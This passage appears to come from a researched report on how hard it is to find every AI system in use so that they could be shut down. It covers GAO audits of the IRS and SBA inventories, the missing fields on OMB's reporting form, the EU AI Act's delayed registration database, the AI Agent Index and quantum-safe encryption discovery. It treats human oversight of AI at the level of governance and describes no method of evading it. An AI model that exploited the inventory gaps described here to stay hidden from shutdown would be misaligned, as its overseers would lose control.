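Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA's reported use cases rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for 22 to 28 percent of the government-wide increase, depending on which 2024 total is right. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much, but that it now included research and development projects it had previously left out.

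### What auditors found in the lists

In December 2023, GAO reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them correct or complete theirs. In its 2026 audit of the IRS, GAO went further by looking for missing entries as well as checking existing ones.

The IRS reported 10 use cases in August 2022 and had 126 by June 2025. It had started 43 of the later additions before the first report. If all 10 original entries were genuine, the first list contained 10 of at least 53 existing use cases, or about a fifth. Some of the 43 may have been exempt from public reporting or outside the definition at the time. Other early use cases may still be missing from the inventory, which would make the true share lower. An AI tool for spotting possible insider threats took more than two and a half years to reach the inventory.

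The auditors also found AI tools that criminal investigators were using to gather online information but had not listed. The investigators said OMB's 2024 rules on commercial tools had been unclear. They said they might also have left out some uses to avoid revealing them to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven to the inventory. As of May 2025, the IRS had not reviewed its existing contracts for AI, and thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined.

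62 of the entries had at least one fault. More than a quarter of use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development listed. The missing status would be the most serious gap in a shutdown, because nobody could tell from the list whether those systems were running.

The IRS team that maintained the inventory lost over three-quarters of its staff in 2025. It suspended its quality reviews and accepted partial entries, some with only a name, a business unit and a contact. Officials said partial information was better than none. That is reasonable for a first list, though the Defense Department's Y2K database had filled up with similar entries. Officials also warned that after so many departures, the remaining staff could have trouble telling which projects were active, paused or cancelled. The Air Force had kept more of its staff, but the National Academies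 found that it made little formal effort to use its Y2K work for later security planning.

A second audit from May, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported its AI uses. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* says the agency published no inventory for 2021 to 2024. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven use cases, none close to full implementation. But ExecutiveGov reports that in 2024 a senator asked why the agency was not disclosing AI it had publicly acknowledged using to detect loan fraud. Either the agency had stopped using that AI or the new inventory omitted it.

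Even a complete federal inventory would be a poor guide for a shutdown. On OMB's form, agencies enter the vendor and the computer system whose security approval covers the AI, which would give engineers somewhere to start. The form has no field for the underlying model, the number of copies or how to stop them. It does have one for whether a deployed high-impact use has a fail-safe to reduce the risk of significant harm. Agencies must list a retired use for one year and can then drop it. A shutdown team would want to keep these entries until somebody had checked that the AI was off, since the Defense Department's Y2K database listed some running systems as closed.

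Contracts and equipment lists also would not show when an employee pasted work into a chatbot from a personal account. Air Force staff who bypassed the approval process still had to buy equipment and connect it to the network, whereas the employee needs only a web browser. The employee may also have broken a rule by using the chatbot, and so may be reluctant to admit it.

### Europe's register and the indexes of agents

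The EU's AI Act requires companies to enter high-risk systems in a central database before putting them into use. High-risk areas include schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. But the European Commission won't set up the database until the second half of 2027, according to Henning's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026).

The EU also postponed its rules for high-risk AI in June 2026, weeks before they were due to take effect, according to Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Henning notes that the amendments did not postpone a separate article on the duty to register. Companies might therefore have had to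 register by 2 August 2026 in a database that did not exist.

The postponement could also leave a permanent gap. Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the rules do not cover systems already on the market when they take effect, unless somebody significantly modifies them. Systems for public authorities come under the rules in 2030, but a hiring system that a company sells before December 2027 could stay outside them indefinitely. A Y2K inventory with this exemption would have left out most legacy code.

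Lawmakers did keep one useful check, which requires a company to register its decision that a system used in a high-risk area is not itself high-risk. This gives regulators a list of self-declared exceptions to examine, although AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticizes the reduction in what companies must publish about them.

Researchers with no legal power to demand answers have also made lists. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) introduced what they called the first public database of deployed agents. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues used AI models to search for candidates and found 95, of which they kept 30. Another website they mention lists more than 600 AI agents and related products. The index is much shorter mainly because the researchers limited it to widely used, general-purpose agents that they could study in depth. They also excluded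 agents that companies use only internally, so the index cannot show how many agents are running.

The index covered 45 items of information for each agent, or 1,350 in all, and found nothing public for 227 of them. The gaps were much worse for safety, where 135 of 240 items had no public information. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The index also found that most agents are not disclosed as AI to users or third parties by default, so somebody looking for agents from outside could not rely on disclosure to find them.

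### The search for vulnerable encryption

Organizations are also searching for encryption that a large quantum computer could break. As The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) explains, such a machine could defeat the public-key methods that protect most of the internet, and NIST has published the first replacement standards. Before owners can switch, they have to find the old methods in their programs, network equipment and suppliers' products, and US federal agencies have had to send the White House budget office yearly lists of vulnerable systems since 2023. Encryption is easier to find than AI in one respect, because its methods have standard names and computers often reveal which one they are using when they connect. But nobody knows when a capable quantum computer will exist, so the work has no natural deadline. A missed system may also give no sign of failure, since an attacker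 could record its messages today and decrypt them years later without the owner finding out.
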